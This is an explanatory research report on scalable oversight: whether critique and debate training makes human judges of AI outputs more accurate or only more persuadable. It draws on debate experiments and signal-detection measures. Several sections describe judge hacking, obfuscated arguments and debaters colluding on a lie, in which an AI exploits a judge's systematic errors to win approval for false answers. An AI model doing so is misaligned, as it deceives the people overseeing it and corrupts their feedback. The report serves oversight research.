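# Whether training in critique and debate makes human judges more accurate or only more persuasive and easier to persuade

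## What is being asked, and how to tell accuracy from persuasion

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where they cannot easily tell good work from bad. In several proposals, a person called the judge reads either a critique, which points out an alleged flaw in an AI's answer, or a debate in which two AI systems defend opposing answers, and then decides what is correct. These proposals work only if judges are correct more often with the arguments than without them.

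Training in critique and debate might make people's verdicts more accurate, and schools have long taught critical thinking and debating for roughly that purpose. But people who learn to criticise arguments might also find more faults in sound answers, as well as in flawed ones, and those who learn to follow a debate closely might become easier for a skilled debater to persuade. Whether training improves accuracy or mainly makes people more fault-finding, more persuasive and more persuadable is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

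### Why people judge answers they could not produce

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the kinds of output they rated highly more likely. The method assumes that raters can tell which output is better, but sometimes they cannot. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Raters also have limited attention, prior beliefs and cognitive biases, and when these push many ratings in the same direction, the model learns the mistake.

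A recent extreme case comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. Only about 300 of the results are in a form that a computer can check, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, and human checking of the whole release could take years. OpenAI also claimed a result in Yang–Mills theory, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* quotes them as saying they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

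Scalable oversight rests on the hope that judging work is easier than producing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a software bug, which is easier to verify once somebody has pointed it out than to find. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) gives the general idea some support. In its experiments, people who answered questions less accurately than an AI were more accurate than it when they critiqued its answers. But the usual outward signs of bad work may be disappearing. The mathematician Terence Tao remarks in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that poor mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing poorly, and that AI has broken that signal.

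### A debate, a consultancy and a critique

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters were people standing in for future AI systems, and the judge was roughly in the position of a layperson listening to experts. The judge first read a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and wrote down a probability for each. Two debaters, each defending one answer, then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. A speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge questioned the debaters, gave new probabilities, and decided whether to continue. The judge's final probabilities were the verdict.

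One question concerned Pashkov, a Russian spy who sells small arms to some Cubans. Debater A argued that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States, and the judge, who had started at 50–50, moved to 70% for B. The judge had overlooked the mention of a cache of arms in A's quotation. A protested, and the judge moved to 60% for A. In the third round, A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and pointed out that the scene B had quoted came earlier in the story. B did not contest this. The judge stopped at 99% for A, whose answer was correct.

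Consultancy, the comparison procedure, keeps the judge, the question and the quotations but has only one adviser, the consultant, who must argue for a randomly assigned answer and so argues for the wrong one half of the time. The consultant gets twice the space per speech. On the Pashkov question, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. The judge asked what evidence an advocate of the other answer would use. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, called it a tough sell, and in eleven speeches never brought up the invoice in the stolen car. The judge ended up giving the wrong answer a 60% probability, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence. Michael and colleagues chose these two transcripts by hand, so they show how the procedures work but not how often either succeeds.

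Other researchers have changed the rules. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds, with 150 words per debater and 300 per consultant, so that judges read the same amount under both procedures. In one version the judge read a finished transcript and could not ask questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both the information gap and the assigned sides. One AI proposes and defends a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second AI agrees or disagrees with it, and an AI judge that sees the whole problem gives the verdict. Removing the information gap matters because any benefit then has to come from better checking, whereas a debate with the gap may help merely by showing the judge passages that the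 judge could not otherwise see.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that consultancy is too easy a baseline to beat, because a judge who always hears both sides will do better than one who hears only one side, which is wrong half the time.

In a critique task, the judge assesses one critic's objections instead of hearing opposing advocates. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with the name of that directory. A second model, trained to write critiques, objects that a user could get around this check with a directory called "/safedir2", because its name starts with the same characters. The judge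 has to decide whether the objection is correct and whether it is serious, and here it is both. But AI critics also report bugs that do not exist and raise trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues therefore had paid reviewers rate each critique separately on whether it caught a bug known in advance, left out any serious problem, and contained invented bugs or quibbles.

Saunders and colleagues divide the work differently, into deciding whether an answer has a flaw, saying what the flaw is, and deciding whether a given critique is valid. In one example, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. A judge could sense that something is wrong with that summary but fail to say what, or could accept a critique that is true but trivial. Their critique model had to produce a critique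 even of a perfect answer, so a critique from it is not evidence of a flaw, and a judge who has learned only to appreciate criticism will be misled by it.

### What "more persuasive" can mean

Training in argument may make a person better at persuading others, which is what debating competitions reward. Persuasion is an effect on listeners, so it doesn't show whether the trained person's own verdicts have improved.

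Trained judges may also change their minds more readily when they hear an argument. This is better called persuadability, and whether it is good or bad depends on which arguments persuade them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people who checked facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when it showed its explanations and conclusions, and less so when it showed only search results and evidence.

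A judge's verdict can also serve as an AI system's reward. In the scheme described in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), two AI systems debate, a person judges, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. The scheme assumes, among other things, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. If judges tend to favour a confident tone, training will favour it too. Winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness as judge approval, in effect how often judges pick a debater's answer, whether or not that answer is true. An AI can therefore become more persuasive through judge hacking, by making wrong answers look right, or without it, by finding better evidence for correct answers.

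Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that bears directly on the reward. They ask how much more an adviser earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

agent score difference = log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the adviser argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the adviser argues for that)

In their example, the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, a difference in log probability of about 0.29. If the judge became easier to persuade in general and these probabilities rose to 0.95 and 0.90, the difference would drop to about 0.05. The judge would believe honest advisers more often than before, but honesty would give them little advantage over lying.

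Training also comes in several kinds. Learning to criticise means searching a text for flaws, usually after being told that there are some to find. Practising debate means defending an assigned side, and a debater on the wrong side benefits from steering attention away from the best evidence. Judging debates means hearing both sides and committing to a verdict, perhaps with feedback afterwards. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate, whereas Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training. These skills probably overlap, but a course in spotting fallacies may not have the same effects as a season on a debating team, and neither necessarily makes someone a good judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the same nineteen people both debated and judged, and twelve of them came from a university debate team, so the results cannot show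 how much each kind of experience contributed to their performance as judges.

### Telling better judgement from readiness to object

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. But accuracy combines two rates that need to be measured separately when a judge checks answers for flaws. The hit rate is the share of flawed answers the judge calls flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers the judge calls flawed. Training can raise the hit rate by making the judge either more discerning or more suspicious of everything, so the false-alarm rate is needed to distinguish the two.

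Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions of this kind, turns the two rates into two other numbers:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(70%) is about 0.52. The picture behind the formulas is simple. Each answer gives the judge some impression of wrongness. Flawed answers give a stronger impression on average than sound ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the judge flags whatever exceeds a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and it is zero for a judge who cannot tell flawed from sound at all. Response bias, c, says where the threshold lies. A positive c belongs to a judge who is reluctant to object, a negative c to one who objects readily. (The formulas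 assume that both curves have the same spread, which real judges need not satisfy exactly.)

For example, a judge might review 100 answers, 50 of which are wrong. Before training, the judge flags 25 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. After training, the judge flags 35 of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
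| Before training | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After training | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

The judge now finds 35 flaws instead of 25 but also condemns ten more sound answers, so accuracy has not changed. Counting only the flaws found would show a 40% improvement. Sensitivity (d′) has fallen slightly, but with only fifty answers of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point, so the fall is best read as no change. The criterion, c, has shifted, because the judge was reluctant to condemn answers and is now slightly too ready to do so.

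The effect on accuracy depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose 10 in 100 are wrong and the judge's two rates are as before. The untrained judge catches 5 of the 10 wrong answers and passes 72 of the 90 sound ones, for an accuracy of 77%. The trained judge catches 7 and passes 54, for an accuracy of 61%. If 90 in 100 were wrong, the same training would raise accuracy from 53% to 69%. So a change in bias is not bad in itself, and it may be desirable where missing a flaw would do serious harm. But telling judges to be stricter might achieve the same without training, and the case with few flaws is realistic. AISI expects that people who audit the work of AI systems will, by default, see material that is nearly all fine.

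Accuracy is also misleading when flaws are rare. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, a judge who never objects scores 90%, which beats the judge in the example both before and after training. Because plain accuracy would favour judges that default to one verdict, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores performance on correct and incorrect answers separately and averages the two. They call accepting a wrong answer a false positive, but in this report's terms it is a miss, not a false alarm.

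*EduPanel* (2026), for example, planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The formulas above give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which means the experts could tell correct ratings from incorrect ones moderately well but were reluctant to object.

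### How a judge can change often and gain nothing

Another way to study the effect of an argument is to ask for a verdict before and after it. A correction is a change from a wrong verdict to a right one, and a reversal is a change from right to wrong. Let p be the initial accuracy, a the share of wrong verdicts that the judge corrects, and b the share of right verdicts that the judge reverses. Then

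change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a judge first gets 60 of 100 verdicts right, then corrects 45% of the 40 wrong ones and reverses 30% of the 60 right ones. That makes 18 corrections and 18 new errors, so accuracy is still 60%, even though changing 36 verdicts makes the judge look open-minded.

The example also shows that a correction rate well above the reversal rate may not improve accuracy. To break even, the ratio of a to b must equal p/(1 − p). A judge who starts at 60% accuracy needs a correction rate 1.5 times the reversal rate, and a judge who starts at 80% needs one four times as high. Indiscriminate persuadability does more harm to judges who start out more accurate, because they have more right verdicts to lose.

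A gain in accuracy can also mislead. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people for probabilities before and after a conversation with an AI model, on questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time. Suppose a participant starts at 60% accuracy and then adopts the model's answer every time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, then a is 75%, b is 25%, and accuracy rises by 15 points without the participant judging anything. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a procedure does better than simply deferring to the model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary procedure in which the judge always believes the AI. It would score very well with today's mostly truthful models but provide no oversight.

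### Confidence

None of these counts can be used to detect an argument that changes how sure a judge is without changing the verdict. Detecting that requires a measure of calibration, the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. A perfectly calibrated judge is right in 70% of the verdicts given at 70% confidence. Michael and colleagues measure calibration error by grouping verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. Suppose a judge gives 50 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, and gives another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. The first band has a gap of 20 points and the second has none, so the calibration error is 10 points.

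Good calibration does not imply good judgement. If half of the answers are wrong, a judge who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Michael and colleagues therefore used a score that rewards judges both for knowing the answer and for reporting their confidence honestly. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3.

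Confidence matters because a supervisor may act only on verdicts that the judge is sure of. Khan and colleagues examined this by setting aside verdicts below a chosen level of confidence and measuring accuracy on the rest. If an argument raises a judge's confidence in a wrong answer from 60% to 95%, the judge's verdict and accuracy stay the same, but the mistake will now pass a filter that would have stopped it before. In one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

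## Three views of what skill in argument does for judgement

People who expect training in critique and debate to improve judges usually think that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so more argument brings out more truth. Others think that skill in argument mainly helps people win, whichever side they are on. A third view is that arguments help only those judges who can check them. Few people hold only one of these views. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original AI debate proposal, has since written about how a judge's systematic mistakes could undermine debate. The first two views also share a source, since a single theory of human reasoning supplies premises for both.

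### Argument favours truth

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete to convince a human judge. The proposal rests on what they call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A false answer has a flaw somewhere, and an opponent as capable as the liar can find it.
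2. The opponent can narrow the dispute until it turns on a point small enough for the judge to settle.
3. The judge settles that point correctly.
4. Training rewards whichever debater wins, so the debaters learn whatever wins.
5. Therefore the debaters learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The original proposal for debate gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would have thought of neither point can still see that the second answers the first. The debate leaves out most of what one might say about Alaska and Bali, but this matters little if both debaters are strong, because a debater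 with a better reply would have used it. Under this proposal, neither debater has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

The mathematical version of the argument puts a short computation, H, in the judge's place. H reads a question and the debaters' statements, then accepts or rejects. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute, the class that computer scientists call P. If an AI may propose a solution x for H to check, H can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check (NP). If an opponent may then object with y, the answer to a question q is yes when

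∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when somebody can make a claim that survives every possible objection. With enough further rounds, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle so much. Suppose a debater claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if the two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after ten halvings a single number is left. The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. For a range up to a billion, thirty halvings would be enough. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited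 computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

Whether people resemble H closely enough is a separate question, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treats as empirical. Irving and Askell suggest that debate acts as an amplifier. A judge who drops a bias once a debater exposes it will end up less biased, while a judge who welcomes anything that confirms the bias will end up more biased. Debate may therefore lead judges towards the truth if their ability is above some threshold and away from it if their ability is below, although Irving and Askell describe the threshold as only an intuition. If it exists, a little training could help a judge just below it a great deal but do almost nothing for one far below. They propose to look for people who judge well, train others through practice, argument mapping or peer review, and test whether the ability carries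 over from one subject to another. It would have to carry over, because researchers can test judges only on questions with known answers but need them for questions whose answers are unknown.

Psychology offers some reason to trust ordinary listeners' judgement of arguments. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that people would stop listening to one another if speakers could mislead them too easily. Listeners therefore exercise what the two call epistemic vigilance, judging how competent and well-meaning a speaker is and checking whether what they hear fits with what they already believe. A speaker they do not trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. Mercier and Sperber claim that people evaluate other people's arguments better than they produce their own, since a listener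 loses by accepting a bad argument, whereas a speaker may gain by making one. In a reply to critics in *Argumentation* (2011), they stress that reasoning serves to evaluate arguments as well as to convince, and so helps people to know things. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

### Where the truth advantage could fail

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, raise several of the best objections to it. The judge may get the decisive point wrong. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters could narrow their dispute to a single inference, which a judge with some logic might check without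 understanding the terms, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this hard to trust. Many questions also require weighing several lines of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one. Finally, training may not keep debaters honest, because once both are honest they may forget how to expose lies, and lying would then become a winning strategy again.

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can fail to reach the right answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate format by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. They study a simplified game in which the debaters can only reveal true facts and the judge draws the correct inference from each. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the honest side can reveal them all and the judge reaches the truth. With fewer turns, this may fail. Suppose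 the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each switch is as likely to be on as off. A debater with ten turns can reveal every switch, but one with five turns can reveal only half. If the opponent stalls by describing something irrelevant, the judge stays at exactly 50%, since even knowing nine of the switches would not help. Few real questions are like this, but training in argument would not help the judge answer one that is.

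### Skill in argument serves persuasion

The theory that people are good at judging arguments as listeners also implies that they are biased as speakers. Psychologists have long known that people do badly at simple logical tasks and look for evidence in favour of what they already think. That is puzzling if reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs. Mercier and Sperber propose that its main function is argumentative, where a function is an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. Human feet can run, but they are better built for walking, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. We would expect an ability that evolved for convincing others to be biased towards one's own side, because someone who spent much effort on the opposing case would be a poor advocate.

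If this is right, practice in argument mostly teaches students to find support for a conclusion they already hold or have to defend, without making their own verdicts more accurate. Their verdicts might even get worse, because on this theory people who reason to defend an opinion can persist in false beliefs and tend to prefer decisions that are easy to justify over better ones.

What reasoning evolved for does not settle what a course in argument can do, however. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument but argues that humans then came to use it for reflective thinking and consequential decisions. Dutilh Novaes, in *The enduring enigma of reason* (2018), disputes that the bias towards one's own side is an adaptation, and considers how social and cultural environments may shape how people produce and evaluate arguments.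 A school or a debating society is such an environment. The theory that reasoning evolved for argument still gives a reason to expect different results from training people to make arguments and training them to assess arguments.

It is also unclear how far the reassuring half of the theory extends to AI debaters. Listeners protect themselves partly by judging a speaker's competence and goodwill, and an AI system may be very competent while its goodwill is in doubt. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that AI systems are not subject to the social norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to delegate work to other people.

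### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another case for pessimism, which makes no assumption about human psychology, challenges the claim that an opponent can find the flaw in a false answer. The argument that debate favours truth depends on that claim. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. They found the problem through practice debates between people.

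Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody knows how to find. The honest debater uses a mathematical test, and a proof that the test works, to show that the number has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two statements must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof contains a mistake without saying where. Barnes and Christiano think the honest side could probably beat this trick by explaining that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, and say they could build obfuscated ones for every physics question they were studying.

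A debater can pick a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, assert it, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater will collect several false but plausible assumptions without having to know which ones are false.

Suppose the resulting argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical, because each step seems correct when checked and an opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. A judge who learned to distrust all such arguments would reject more false conclusions but also more true ones, which is a change in response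 bias, not sensitivity. The judge does much better if the argument can tolerate some errors. If it fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 50 random checks will expose a bad argument more than 99% of the time.

Theorists have tried to repair debate along these lines. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. However, the debater must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, aims to remove that requirement. A prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator states how probable each one is. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim for which the estimate is wrong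 and say whether it is too high or too low. If nobody can locate an error, the estimator wins, so obscurity puts the prover who introduces it at a disadvantage. On average, an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover using roughly as much computation.

The guarantee for honest provers is weaker. A prover with a correct answer can count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original paper's definition of stability.) Some true claims may have no stable argument that a prover could find efficiently, and the protocol rejects those claims. In signal detection terms, it tolerates more false alarms (rejecting true claims) to avoid misses (accepting false ones). Like the earlier theorems, the result assumes that the human answers are correct, so the protocol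 removes one way for a liar to win but does not reduce the judge's own errors.

### Judge hacking

Those errors underlie the argument that an AI rewarded for winning will learn to exploit its judges. The AI tries many arguments, and training reinforces those that win, whether or not they are true. If people make any systematic mistake that helps a debater win, such as overlooking a certain kind of statistical error, the AI is likely to learn to exploit it, even without intending to deceive anybody. Irving and Askell remark that a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

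A low error rate does little to protect a judge from an AI that can choose among many arguments. Suppose a judge falls for only 2% of the bad arguments for a false answer, and an AI can generate 100 of them and has learned to predict which will work. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one argument would work is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the judge would do against a debater who has trained on that judge. For the same reason, Irving and Askell insist that experiments use the best debaters available. With unpractised debaters, honesty might win only because none of them had learned to lie well.

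The obvious reply is that the other debater will expose the trick, since doing so wins the debate. Irving and colleagues rely on this even when an AI tries to manipulate the judge outright. They concede that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but they expect that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would be worse, because the two could then agree on a consistent lie. Whether competition helps depends on how judges respond when someone points out their mistake. If they correct it, a liar gains nothing by exploiting the weakness. If the bad argument still persuades them, as a visual illusion persists after it has been explained, competition will not help. Training in fallacies might teach judges to correct their mistakes, or it might produce people who can name a fallacy and still fall for it.

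### Arguments help when the judge can check them

Whether exposing a mistake works depends largely on whether the judge can see that it is a mistake. Elasky and colleagues make this into a definite claim about their debates between a proposer and a critic. In their account the critic gives the judge a usable advantage only if two conditions hold:

- The critic is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the question and the proposed answer.
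- The judge treats what the critic says as a claim to verify, and not as testimony to summarise.

The first condition is easy to justify, because a critic who classifies no better than the judge has nothing to add on balance. The need for the second is less obvious, because a judge would also improve by simply believing a better critic, as people in the earlier example did by adopting the answers of a model that was usually right.

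The difference between believing objections and checking them appears mainly when the critic's behaviour changes. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones. A judge who believes every objection is right 80% of the time. Another judge checks the objections and upholds 90% of those against wrong answers and 25% of those against sound ones. This judge has a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and is right 83.5% of the time, which is only slightly better. If the critic then learns to object to everything, the believing judge's accuracy drops to 50%. The checking judge, if just as good at checking the new objections, has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, and is still right 82.5% of the time. Checking therefore mainly protects against a bad or dishonest adviser, which is the kind of case oversight is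 meant for.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a dispute that a judge can check. One AI writes a large software change, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The two narrow the dispute to a call to a software library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to whether the version in use matches that documentation. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. At the other extreme, Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Most questions lie in between, and a dispute about the likely effects of a new law may never come down to anything a judge can look up.

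The checking view overlaps a good deal with the view that argument favours truth, since both need a judge who can settle the last point in dispute. But the checking view does not assume that people can generally do this, and it shifts the focus away from skill in argument. A judge who knows the subject, has time and can run a test may gain more from a critique than one who has studied fallacies for a year.

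This view risks becoming true by definition. If researchers use the fact that arguments helped a judge to infer that the judge could check them, they have not explained why the arguments helped. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by measuring the two conditions separately, and they suggest doing so before anyone relies on a critic. But the conditions always held or failed together in the five pairs of AI models they studied, so it is possible that only one of them matters. Elasky and colleagues describe the extension to subjects without automatic checks as a hypothesis.

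### When the judge makes systematic mistakes

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how a debate could reach the right answer even though some of the judge's answers will be wrong. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob also picks a rule for rejecting some of the judge's answers and may replace those with his own, provided the rule covers at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when her claim has an argument that survives any such replacements. An argument that depends on one human judgement will usually fail, since Bob can overturn that judgement, but one that reaches its conclusion by several separate routes may succeed.

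Irving acknowledges that the fraction ε has to refer to some population of questions, and that trained debaters may put very unusual questions to the judge. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong in most debates if the debaters steer towards that 1%. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. He also worried that even a small ε might let Bob overturn every judgement relevant to a particular claim, so that Alice could hardly ever win. Irving replied that bigger teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, though he admitted this is not a great solution.

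Besides the usual aim of making judges' errors rarer, the proposal suggests that training should make those errors less alike and easier to locate, because Irving expects that developers can deal with known errors by other means. A course that left people with fewer errors but taught them all to make the same ones could do more harm than good.

### Where the views predict different results

All three views are compatible with debate helping judges when there is an information gap. Other findings would distinguish the views better, especially how accuracy changes as debaters become more skilled. The predictions below follow from the arguments above, but the people who made those arguments have not stated every prediction in this form.

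| Question | If argument favours truth | If it mainly serves persuasion | If it depends on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a debate help judges who can already see all the evidence? | Yes, because debaters find flaws that judges would miss | Little, and it may raise confidence in wrong verdicts | Only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge and the judge verifies the objections |
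| What happens as debaters become more persuasive? | Accuracy rises, because honest debaters gain more | Accuracy stalls or falls, especially if debaters train on the judge | Accuracy rises on checkable questions only |
| What does teaching people to find flaws change? | Sensitivity improves | Response bias shifts towards objecting | Sensitivity improves where the trainees can test an objection |
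| What does practice in debating do to debaters' own beliefs? | They become more accurate | They drift towards whatever side the debaters have defended | They improve only if preparation involves checking evidence |
| What do AI critiques add? | More flaws found and better verdicts | More objections, including false ones that judges accept | Better verdicts from judges who verify, and none from those who defer to a critic no better than themselves |
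| Can training or selection produce better judges? | Yes, and the skill carries over to new subjects | Gains shrink once debaters adapt | Knowledge, tools and time help more than general skill in argument |

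## Does reading a debate make human judges more accurate?

In the two most recent experiments with human judges, people gave correct verdicts more often after a debate between two AIs than before it. The gain was about 7 percentage points on claims about COVID-19 and about 16 on little-known facts about science and technology. Earlier experiments, in which judges answered questions about a text without reading all of it, gave mixed results. The debaters in these experiments generally knew things that the judges did not, so some of the gain may come from the facts they mentioned rather than their argument.

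### Debates about a hidden text

In two experiments published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, whether each side had one turn to argue or two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these debates as short and conducted without full access to the information.

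These failures are only weak evidence against debate. When each debater makes only one statement, they have no chance to expose each other's errors. Debates with two turns are a somewhat better test, but in the debate about the spy Pashkov, the judge did not see the decisive passage until the third round.

Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023, in a study that let judges continue a debate for as many rounds as they liked. With skilled human debaters, judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after consultancies.

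Guessing between two answers without seeing the story would be right about half of the time, so both procedures evidently helped. But both showed judges parts of the story. A consultant can quote as freely as a debater, but one with the wrong answer has good reason to leave out the best evidence. If judges were right 90% of the time with honest consultants, for example, an overall accuracy of 74% would mean only 58% with dishonest ones. In a debate, one side always gains by quoting the decisive passage. The ten-point lead could therefore come entirely from judges seeing better evidence, rather than from the exchange of arguments improving their reasoning.

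Debate's lead over consultancy also disappeared when AI models did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference too small to show that debate was worse. The AI models of 2023 may have been poor debaters, or unconvincing when they lied as consultants.

Michael and colleagues also found large differences between judges. Chance alone would produce some of them. If a judge's long-run accuracy is 84%, their score over 20 debates has a standard error of about 8 points, so a score of 70% or 95% would not be very surprising. But to the extent that the differences are real, the average depends on who judged. This group was small and made up largely of university debaters, so it may be a poor guide to how well other people would judge.

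### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

People often already have an opinion on a question, but those judges were unlikely to have one about an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore looked for people with firm views on COVID-19. They screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical of those views. These judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

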